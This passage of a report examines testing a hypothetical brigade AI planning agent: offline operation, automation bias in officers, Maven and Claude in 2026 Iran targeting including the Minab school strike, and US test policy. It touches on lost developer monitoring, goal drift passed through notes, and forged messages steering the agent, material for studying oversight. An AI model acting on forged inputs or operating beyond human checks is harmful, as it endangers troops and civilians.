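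Reconnecting can cause more trouble than the outage if the two sides have made conflicting decisions. Suppose that while the link is down, the forward agent proposes sending the last 5,000 litres at a depot to one company, and an officer at the forward post approves it. Meanwhile, the main headquarters promises the same fuel to another company. A common rule for merging databases is to keep the latest entry, which would delete one of the promises without alerting anyone. The software should show both to an officer. Better still, the brigade could divide the stock before the link drops, with 3,000 litres for the forward post to allocate and 2,000 for headquarters. This avoids the conflict, but one share may go unused while the other runs short.

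The developer also can no longer monitor the agent. Under the agreement described above, OpenAI runs its own safety software around the model, updates the programs that detect misuse, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. A model on a brigade's own computer has none of these safeguards unless the brigade provides them. If the developer discovers a new attack, the fix can't reach the agent until someone restores a link or brings it on a disk.

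A local log can preserve the evidence, but sending it back takes bandwidth. At 200 proposals a day, each with 50 steps of ten kilobytes, the day's log would be 100 megabytes and take more than two hours to send over a link of 100 kilobits per second. The brigade could send only the tool calls, errors and approvals at first, and keep the full trajectories on disk until the link improves.

### A local model, a remote model or both

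A large remote model is usually more capable, and its developer can monitor and update it. A small local model keeps working when the link fails and lets the headquarters avoid transmitting, but the brigade has to power it, protect it from capture and maintain it. Many designs combine the two. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) also describes a middle option, a nearby server that supports several devices. The brigade could put this server in a headquarters vehicle and connect its companies to it over short-range radio.

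The best choice depends largely on how often the link works. Suppose the remote model produces a workable proposal 95% of the time and the local one 85%, and urgent requests can't wait for the link to return. The table shows the share of requests that get a workable proposal.

| Link available | Remote only | Local only | Remote, with local as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 85.5% | 85% | 94% |
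| 70% | 66.5% | 85% | 92% |
| 40% | 38% | 85% | 89% |

With these invented figures, the remote model loses its advantage once the link is down more than about a tenth of the time. A monthly average would also overstate its usefulness, because an enemy will try to jam the link when the brigade most needs help. For routine requests that can wait a few hours, the remote model looks much better than it does in the table.

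The mixture does best in every row, but the table does not account for problems in switching between models. The local model may take over partway through a task that the larger model began, and inherit notes and half-tested assumptions it would not have produced itself. Goal drift can also carry over through such notes, so the switch back to the remote model needs testing too. Staff should be able to see which model wrote each proposal, since they may need to check the local model's proposals more closely.

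Experiments on this choice are still far from real operations. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four defenders guarding an area against intruders, with language models making the decisions. In one arrangement, a single model commanded the team. In another, each defender's model helped it bid for tasks, and ordinary software settled any clashes. When messages were lost in bursts, reports were false or radio range was short, the share of runs in which intruders got through rose by 10 to 18 percentage points for the team with a single commander. For the bidding team, it changed by at most 5 points.

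Defenders who chose tasks separately, without the software that settled clashes, did about as badly overall as the commander's team, so local control was not enough by itself. On a perfect network, a more capable model in the commander's role cut that team's failures by 12 points, which supports using a large model when the link is good. The simulation used a flat arena and paused while the models answered, so it can't show how much a slow connection would hurt performance. It does suggest that several forward copies of the brigade agent would need a reliable way to divide trucks and fuel among themselves.

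Companies already sell systems that combine remote and local models. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) describes a laptop-sized product that, according to its maker, switches automatically from remote models to local ones. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026) reports the company's claim that its audit logs and controls remain in place when the connection is lost. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* claims that the company's local model for the Army cuts errors by up to 37%, on benchmarks created as part of the same partnership.

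These claims justify inviting the companies to a test. Neither article about the laptop gives an error rate after the switch. The laptop's supported local models include Gemma 4, the family in which Jang and colleagues found the doubling of wrong tool calls. The product may not have this fault, but a buyer should ask which version it runs and how the company compressed the model.

### A short test sequence

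The brigade's testers could take the exact computer, model and software that will go forward and put them through five stages.

1. **Bench.** Run the field version and the original on the same 300 cases, in a cool room with a good link. Compare wrong tool calls, broken prohibitions and admissions of failure as well as correct proposals. If the two differ, the results from the data centre don't carry over.
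2. **Heat.** Run the agent at full load for at least three hours, in its real case and at the highest temperature expected inside the vehicle. Record the time per proposal throughout, and check whether the computer recovers without a restart.
3. **Jamming.** Keep the link alive but unreliable, and lose messages in bursts. In the simulation by Ullah and colleagues, scattered losses changed results by no more than 2 points, while bursts with the same average rate raised the commander's failures by 10. A test with scattered losses alone could therefore look reassuring and be wrong.
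4. **Disconnection.** Cut the link before, during and after each kind of tool call, as Hu did with tool failures. Count invented answers, uses of expired data and cases where the agent did not tell the staff that it was offline.
5. **Reconnection.** Restore the link after ten minutes, after eight hours and after two days, with conflicting changes planted on both sides. Count duplicate proposals, lost ones and conflicts that never reached an officer.

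An agent that passes all five tests should then run under heat, jamming and lost connections at the same time, with the brigade's own soldiers making the repairs. In the Mojave the failures were connected, because an overheated satellite terminal also slowed the network.

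## Testing whether operators can check the agent in time

Many of these safeguards rely on an officer to catch whatever gets past them. If the hypothetical brigade agent bases a proposal on a forged report or an expired fuel figure, an officer has to notice the error and reject the proposal. Richard and colleagues include this human check among the eight assumptions that agents weaken, but they did not assess ways to test it because that requires experiments with people. The brigade would have to run such experiments on its officers and the agent together.

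### What supervision takes

Richard and colleagues draw on research into people who supervise automated vehicles and robots. A supervisor needs to understand accurately what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it tends to fail. An officer who sees a proposed route, but not the six-hour-old bridge report behind it, has a poor understanding of what the system is doing. The supervisor also needs enough time to act before harm follows, a manageable number of things to watch, and the authority to stop the system. Having to justify every rejection to a colonel weakens that authority.

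Automation usually improves routine work and reduces workload, but it also makes people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the machine fails. The time available is one of the strongest predictors of whether a supervisor takes over successfully, and it often matters more than experience. If a brigade's supervisor has only two minutes to step in, assigning a more senior officer may not make up for the lack of time.

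Officers may be able to keep up with an agent's average workload but not its peaks. If each of the brigade agent's 200 daily proposals takes five minutes to check, the total is just under 17 hours, which two officers on alternating 12-hour shifts can handle. But if 50 proposals arrive in the worst hour of a battle, the officer on duty has more than four hours of checking to do. The officer must either let urgent requests wait far beyond the promised 15 minutes or spend only 72 seconds on each proposal.

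### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

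Other studies found less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists showed it even though they were experts at a familiar task, so a brigade can't assume that its officers' expertise will protect them.

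The closest military evidence is fairly encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 young people with a university education in nine countries. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

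The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the claim is true, but it means that a vendor's exaggerated test results could make officers less careful.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. Some of them may simply have been confident in their first answer. As an example of distrust, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

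Answering a survey about aircraft shapes is very different from working in a headquarters under attack, and the design could not measure what happens when the AI fails to flag a problem. The survey does show that automation bias varies between groups. Training may explain some of the cadets' advantage, though the experiment did not test that.

Making the agent more accurate won't necessarily make the team safer by the same amount. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the brigade agent makes 28 wrong proposals a day and officers catch 80% of them. An update halves the errors to 14, but the officers check less carefully and catch only 60%. In both cases, between five and six wrong proposals a day get through.

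The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. It is less clear whether time pressure strengthens the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. A language model's fluent explanations could plausibly also make people more trusting than a bare label would, but none of the studies in the clinical review tested this directly.

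### Patriot and Lavender

In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which conditioned their operators to trust them. A Defense Science Board task force found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little without another source of information. The supervisor of a general-purpose agent has much more to keep track of than the operators of Patriot, a mature system with one narrow job.

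The evidence about Lavender is more disputed. Israel's military used this system in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people, that officers estimated its error rate at 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. If those figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people, and a single reviewer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours.

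The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, even careful reviewers would have approved many doubtful targets, because the rules allowed it. A test of reviewers should therefore record both the threshold they are applying and how accurately they apply it.

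### Maven in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran provides the largest public example of targeting with a general-purpose model. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Project Maven has since claimed a pace of 5,000 targets in a day. These accounts don't make clear how much of the work Claude did as an agent working over many steps and how much in answer to single requests.

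A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. The table shows how many people it would take to give each target 30 minutes of one person's attention, and how much time each target would get if ten people divided the work. The calculations are based on each person working one 12-hour shift a day without breaks. The 30 minutes is an illustrative assumption, not a military standard.

| Targets a day | One target every | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each | Time per target with ten reviewers |
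|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over the 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 14 | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 42 | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 208 | 1.4 minutes |

Forty-two reviewers is not many for a major headquarters, and staff can prepare an opening list over days or weeks, so the pace of the first day doesn't prove that people skipped the checks. But if an imagery specialist, a targeting officer and a lawyer each needed half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 125 people and 5,000 would take 625. Kane and Chaudhry also mention a goal among intelligence officials of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At 30 minutes per decision, that would require 500 people working at all times.

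The software is partly meant to reduce the number of people needed. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people and Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But a smaller staff also means far fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials gave an early death toll of at least 168. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports 156, including 120 children.

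The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

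Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people, not AI, for the stale data. Kane and Chaudhry also think the evidence points to broader failures in the targeting system rather than a discrete AI error. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry also told the Los Angeles Times that the intelligence was out of date, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information.

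Old data and automation bias both contributed if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone or something had checked the entry. But the officials spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry, and their account doesn't establish that the staff who reviewed the school made this assumption. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike.

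A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

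By early March a preliminary US review had found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

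The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on those teams reviewed the school. With 1,000 targets in a day, one person on a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check a different source. Maven's entry agreed with the main database because one came from the other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The useful evidence was in recent images, the analyst's note and the school's own website. Several people in a chain of approval can all miss the same error in this way. Two officers who each independently catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%, but the second adds nothing if both look at the same screen and miss the same errors.

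### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case during the war, a check caught an AI error, but very late. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report, based on four unnamed sources, that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese vessel's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

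Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source said that it "almost started a war".

The official format probably made the claim harder to doubt. An officer who reads the claim in a familiar intelligence report has less reason to ask for the manifest than one who knows that a chatbot identified the cargo. The brigade's test should therefore include people further down the line who read the agent's work but haven't seen the agent. If the agent's fuel estimate reappears in a commander's briefing, testers can check whether the commander can tell where the number came from.

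### Evidence that soldiers can keep up

In a study dated 30 September 2026, the Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers operate a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles in a two-week simulation. Military Times reports that the group included two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and smaller drones that the vehicles shared, and that people controlled the opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. They rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex.

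This counts against the idea that soldiers are inevitably overwhelmed when they supervise several autonomous systems. The opposing force also makes it a more demanding test than a survey. A retired colonel and a retired command sergeant major have argued that brigades should train with large numbers of such systems at home, so that soldiers find the failures before they deploy.

But 13 soldiers in one simulated formation can't represent a brigade, and a robotic vehicle's failures are usually easier to see than those of an agent that writes plans. Workload ratings are also an incomplete measure of supervision, because officers who have stopped checking will find the work easy. In a follow-up, researchers could plant errors in the same simulation and test whether the soldiers catch as many in the complex missions as in the simple ones.

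### Planting errors and counting catches

The brigade's testers could do this during an exercise by slipping, for example, four wrong proposals a day among the agent's usual 200 for 15 days. If the officers rejected 48 of the 60, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 68% to 88%, assuming the cases are independent. If the agent made 28 wrong proposals a day in the theatre, as estimated earlier, between three and nine would get through each day.

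The testers should plant errors of different kinds, such as:

- a fuel figure that the latest report plainly contradicts;
- an old record whose correction sits in another system, as at Minab;
- a sensible plan that depends entirely on one forged message;
- a missing proposal, where a company is about to run out of fuel and the agent does not mention it.

Without the last kind, the test would measure only whether officers reject bad advice, and not whether they notice the agent's silence.

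The planted errors have to be rare. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and officers who saw that many would soon start checking everything. The officers should know that the exercise includes planted errors, but not when they will appear. If an officer accepts a planted proposal, someone has to remove it before it reaches a truck driver.

Tempo matters just as much. The 80% catch rate could combine 45 catches out of 48 in quiet hours with three out of 12 in the busiest hours. The brigade would then have little protection when it most needed it, and the average would hide this. Testers should measure the catch rate after several days of continuous work and report the worst hours and the night shift separately. If the rate falls sharply above 20 proposals an hour, the mission envelope needs an hourly limit as well as the daily one.

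Testers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by having officers write down their own decision on a sample of cases before they see the agent's. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that counts cases where a person abandons a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. An officer who would have chosen the mined road anyway needs better information, while one who changed a correct answer to match the agent's may need different training or a different display.

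Medical researchers have a good design for the comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive some wrong recommendations from a language model with doctors who receive only correct ones. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, randomly assigns the doctors to the two groups and has assessors grade their answers without knowing each doctor's group. A brigade could add a third group of officers who plan without the agent, because staff also miss errors in each other's plans.

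The display is worth testing the same way. More information about what a system is doing often helps, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance when they are hard to read or only make an answer sound plausible. Testers could give one group of officers the agent's written justification and another the dated source reports, then compare how many planted errors each group catches and how quickly.

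### Logging rejections

Once the agent is in use, planted errors become riskier, and the brigade will rely more on its records of what officers accept and reject. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well officers catch errors. A 99% rate could mean that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and officers catch every error, or that it is wrong 14% of the time and they catch one error in 14. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations and why.

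The record is much more useful if it includes the officers' reasons. Ten rejections marked "bridge closed" point to a fault in the road data, while ten marked "commander's priority changed" suggest that the agent is missing orders. But if the form asks for a reason only after a rejection, accepting is easier, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that officers would then correct the agent less. The brigade could have officers tap a reason from a short list whether they accept or reject, and interview them later about unusual reasons.

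Testers should also have a second officer grade a random sample of decisions later, with plenty of time and better information, to estimate how many good proposals the original officers rejected and how many bad ones they approved. Testers need both figures because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, but the brigade would get no use from the agent.

### Whether faster staffs could reduce civilian harm

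These systems could also help protect civilians. Software could compare every site on a list of 1,000 with recent images, analysts' old notes and public websites, which a human staff would rarely have time to do. Even a tool that only speeds up writing target lists frees hours that officers could spend on the doubtful cases, so withholding it could lead to more deaths.

There are small signs that this can work. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many it had caught or missed, or how many false alarms it had raised. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so don't get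 them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

A staff exercise could provide some of the missing evidence. Two comparable teams, one with the agent and one without, would work through the same list of sites by the same deadline. The list would include schools and clinics that an old database wrongly marks as military. Testers would count the protected sites that each team approved and the valid targets it rejected. Without a fixed list and deadline, the team with the agent may use the time it saves to approve more targets instead of checking them.

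Evidence from a war would have to come from assessments after the strikes. Investigators could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI support, for strikes with similar targets, weapons and surroundings. They could use casualty counts from both the military and outside sources. Lewis considers the lack of such checks a bigger risk than the choice between a human and a machine decision-maker.

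They would also need to count the total number of strikes that kill civilians. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. If AI halved the share of strikes that killed civilians, from 2% to 1%, but the number of strikes rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the total would still rise from 20 to 30.

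## Deciding whether to field the agent

The brigade's testers now have error rates, a red team's report, heat logs and a measure of how often the officers caught errors. A commander or programme official, not the testers, decides whether to field the agent. In a US unit, that person would normally want four documents first, each from a different office.

### Four documents

| Document | Question | Who signs |
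|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Does the agent do its job, in which conditions, and how does it fail? | The test organisation |
| Authority to operate | Would the software endanger the network it runs on? | The official responsible for the network's security |
| Legal review | May the unit lawfully use it for this purpose? | Military lawyers |
| Acceptance of risk | Is the benefit worth the failures that remain? | The commander, or someone more senior |

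People easily confuse the first two. Kane and Chaudhry stress that a security review and a capability evaluation deal with different questions. Suppose reviewers find that the invented brigade agent has read-only accounts, encrypted storage and no known flaws in its software libraries, and they grant it an authority to operate. Those findings would still be true if 14% of the agent's proposals were wrong.

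Security approval takes so long that a staff may treat it as proof of much more than network security. Kane and Chaudhry report that one authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that none of the Pentagon decision-makers in a mid-2026 survey reported a time under six months. Offices are supposed to accept each other's reviews but often redo them in full. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security approval the default for models that change often, but only if the capability evaluation remains a separate check that nobody can relax.

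The four documents also have to describe the same agent. If the testers evaluated the spring model and the security team approved the summer one, the brigade has no complete approval for either. A record of the models, versions and significant datasets used, placed at the front of the brigade's file, would expose a mismatch. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that write software with AI to record the same details and include them in the software's evidence package.

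The commander's signature means little unless the form states the remaining risk in numbers. The testers expect 28 wrong proposals a day in the theatre, and officers catch about 80% of planted errors, so five or six wrong proposals would reach units each day. A commander who signs a form that rates the risk as "moderate" may not know this. Under US safety practice for military equipment, more senior officials decide whether to accept more serious risks. For the same reason, a brigade commander should not be the only person to accept a risk that falls mainly on civilians or on an ally's troops.

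### What US policy requires

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) on 9 January. Under the strategy, officials must eliminate "blockers", including testing, certification and authorities to operate, when these inhibit rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Most of the Pentagon's test manuals are policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive them.

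The strategy also sets the 30-day target for having vendors' latest models ready to deploy, and makes it a primary criterion for buying models. The target applies to delivery, so a brigade doesn't have to put a new model into its planning agent on the thirtieth day. But the strategy reserves none of the 30 days for testing, and it requires officials to report monthly on how quickly projects deploy. An office that superiors judge on speed has little reason to hold a model back. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the strategy includes no estimate of either risk.

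President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses it of paying only lip service to constitutional rights.

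The memorandum is stricter on testing than those descriptions suggest. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, so the brigade's testers would have to look beyond those conditions. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help the brigade keep the configuration it tested.

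Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work and directs no money to it. The published text requires only access to new models "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deployment within a month, but the 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. The memorandum did order standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review these methods before any publication, so outsiders may not learn whether they exist.

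Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Many weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action must also go through a senior review before development and again before fielding. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The law firm Crowell wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update might radically change the American approach. No revised directive was publicly known by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly.

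Pentagon officials approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is consistent with the revision, because the passage about AI initiating actions comes from a chapter on the future.

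### Who is left to check

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon's independent test office, which by law approves the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. Kane and Chaudhry write that the order roughly halved the office and allowed seven days to carry out the changes, and that the office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. An agent that a brigade obtains through an existing software contract might never have been on that list.

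DOT&E's latest annual report, *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), opens with the priorities of its acting director, Carroll Quade. He wants test ranges that can imitate enemy systems equipped with AI, and says it is more critical than ever to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as AI spreads. Both would help the brigade. He also wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests, and to use data from early operations. That would save time, but an evaluation that draws on the vendor's data is less independent, so it should state who produced each result.

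Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also wants test policy to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly did not require them to involve testers early, test in repeated short rounds, build digital models of the system or keep gathering feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit covered weapons in general, but its advice suits agents well. If testers had joined the brigade project at the start, they could have asked for a complete log of the agent's tool calls before anyone wrote the software.

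A second GAO report, from 14 October 2026, dealt directly with AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials from ten of more than 300 projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may excuse some of these gaps. The division that teaches the guidelines was allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts as of February. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staff shortage and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, and the Pentagon agreed.

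Congress had already tried to expand the Pentagon's capacity to test and oversee AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional team to evaluate AI, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing it. On 18 August, Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had established none of the three, although all their deadlines had passed. The act also directs the department to set up a university AI institute, though mainly for research and training. Meanwhile, the number of AI vendors cleared for the most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight in May.

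### The argument for speed

Hegseth starts his case with rivals, saying in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The war in Ukraine supports his point, since estimates attribute about 70% of Russian casualties to drones, many of them cheap and recent. A force that had waited ten years for a perfect drone would have fought without one. Kane and Chaudhry accept that there is a race but think the military that integrates AI most broadly will win it, not the one that fields the most advanced system first. If they are right, a month of testing is a short delay compared with the years it takes to train staffs and connect databases.

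The next premise is that slow approval leaves the brigade with an obsolete model. If a security approval takes 15 months and the vendor replaces its model every three, the approved model may be five versions old when the brigade first uses it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid AI subscription, what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but many office workers would recognise the difference. Opponents can answer that the brigade should test faster, for instance by rerunning stored cases overnight, and that a newer model may be worse at this particular job.

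It is also unclear how much of the delay testing causes. GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO considers this misleading because many began with unrealistic plans, which the tests only revealed. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive tests would not fix those plans.

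The best premise, to my mind's plainest reading of the evidence on agents, is that people learn from use.

The January strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". Soldiers will ask an agent for things that no tester imagined, and a real enemy will test it better than a red team can. But a unit learns only if someone counts the errors. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody can say how many of Maven's object identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, even after 38 days of heavy use.

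An invented calculation shows when early fielding pays. Suppose the brigade's staff, working alone, let companies run short of fuel ten times a month. There is a 60% chance that the agent would cut this to six and a 40% chance that it would raise it to 18. One month of testing, or one month of careful counting in use, would reveal which. Over six months, the expected number of shortages is:

| Policy | 60% chance the agent helps | 80% chance the agent helps |
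|---|---|---|
| Test for a month, then field it only if it helps | 48 | 44 |
| Field it now, count for a month, withdraw it if it harms | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Field it now and never count | 64.8 | 50.4 |

If there are good reasons to expect a benefit, fielding at once is slightly better, provided that the brigade counts. Not counting is the worst policy in both columns. The calculation assumes that the staff will notice a shortage and can correct it. That assumption is reasonable for most fuel deliveries, but a similar one would not be reasonable for a strike on the wrong building.

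### The argument for testing first

Heidy Khlaaf, whose views the AI Now Institute published, argued in 2025 that public results for four commercial models the Pentagon had just bought would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military work, and that proper testing takes much longer than those contracts allowed. Supporters of speed can reply that the models have improved greatly since then and should be compared with tired staff, not with a fixed threshold. That is a fair reply, but making the comparison still requires testing.

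The second premise is that testers should be independent of vendors. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon that relies on vendors' own benchmarks, so the companies selling the agents also judge them. The practical objection is that there are too few independent testers, so requiring them could block every agent for years. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, and they name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as places that already do classified evaluations. Until such centres have enough staff, it would make sense to reserve their time for agents whose mistakes could kill people.

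They also argue that testing speeds up adoption, because operators bypass tools they don't trust. GenAI.mil's rapid growth counts against this, since well over a million people took it up without any published test of how well it does their jobs. But it is much easier to trust a machine to draft memos than to move a convoy. Testing can also increase misplaced trust unless officers learn where the agent failed. The West Point cadets followed advice more readily when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

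The last premise is that some errors in war are irreversible. Opponents reply that delay can also do irreversible harm, if an agent would have spotted the mined bridge that the staff missed. Which argument is stronger depends on the agent's task. Learning from use is sensible for an agent that plans ration deliveries, because a month of bad proposals would do little harm and be easy to notice. An agent that nominates targets needs evidence before it is fielded, because a single error may kill dozens of people and stay hidden for months.

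### The dispute with Anthropic

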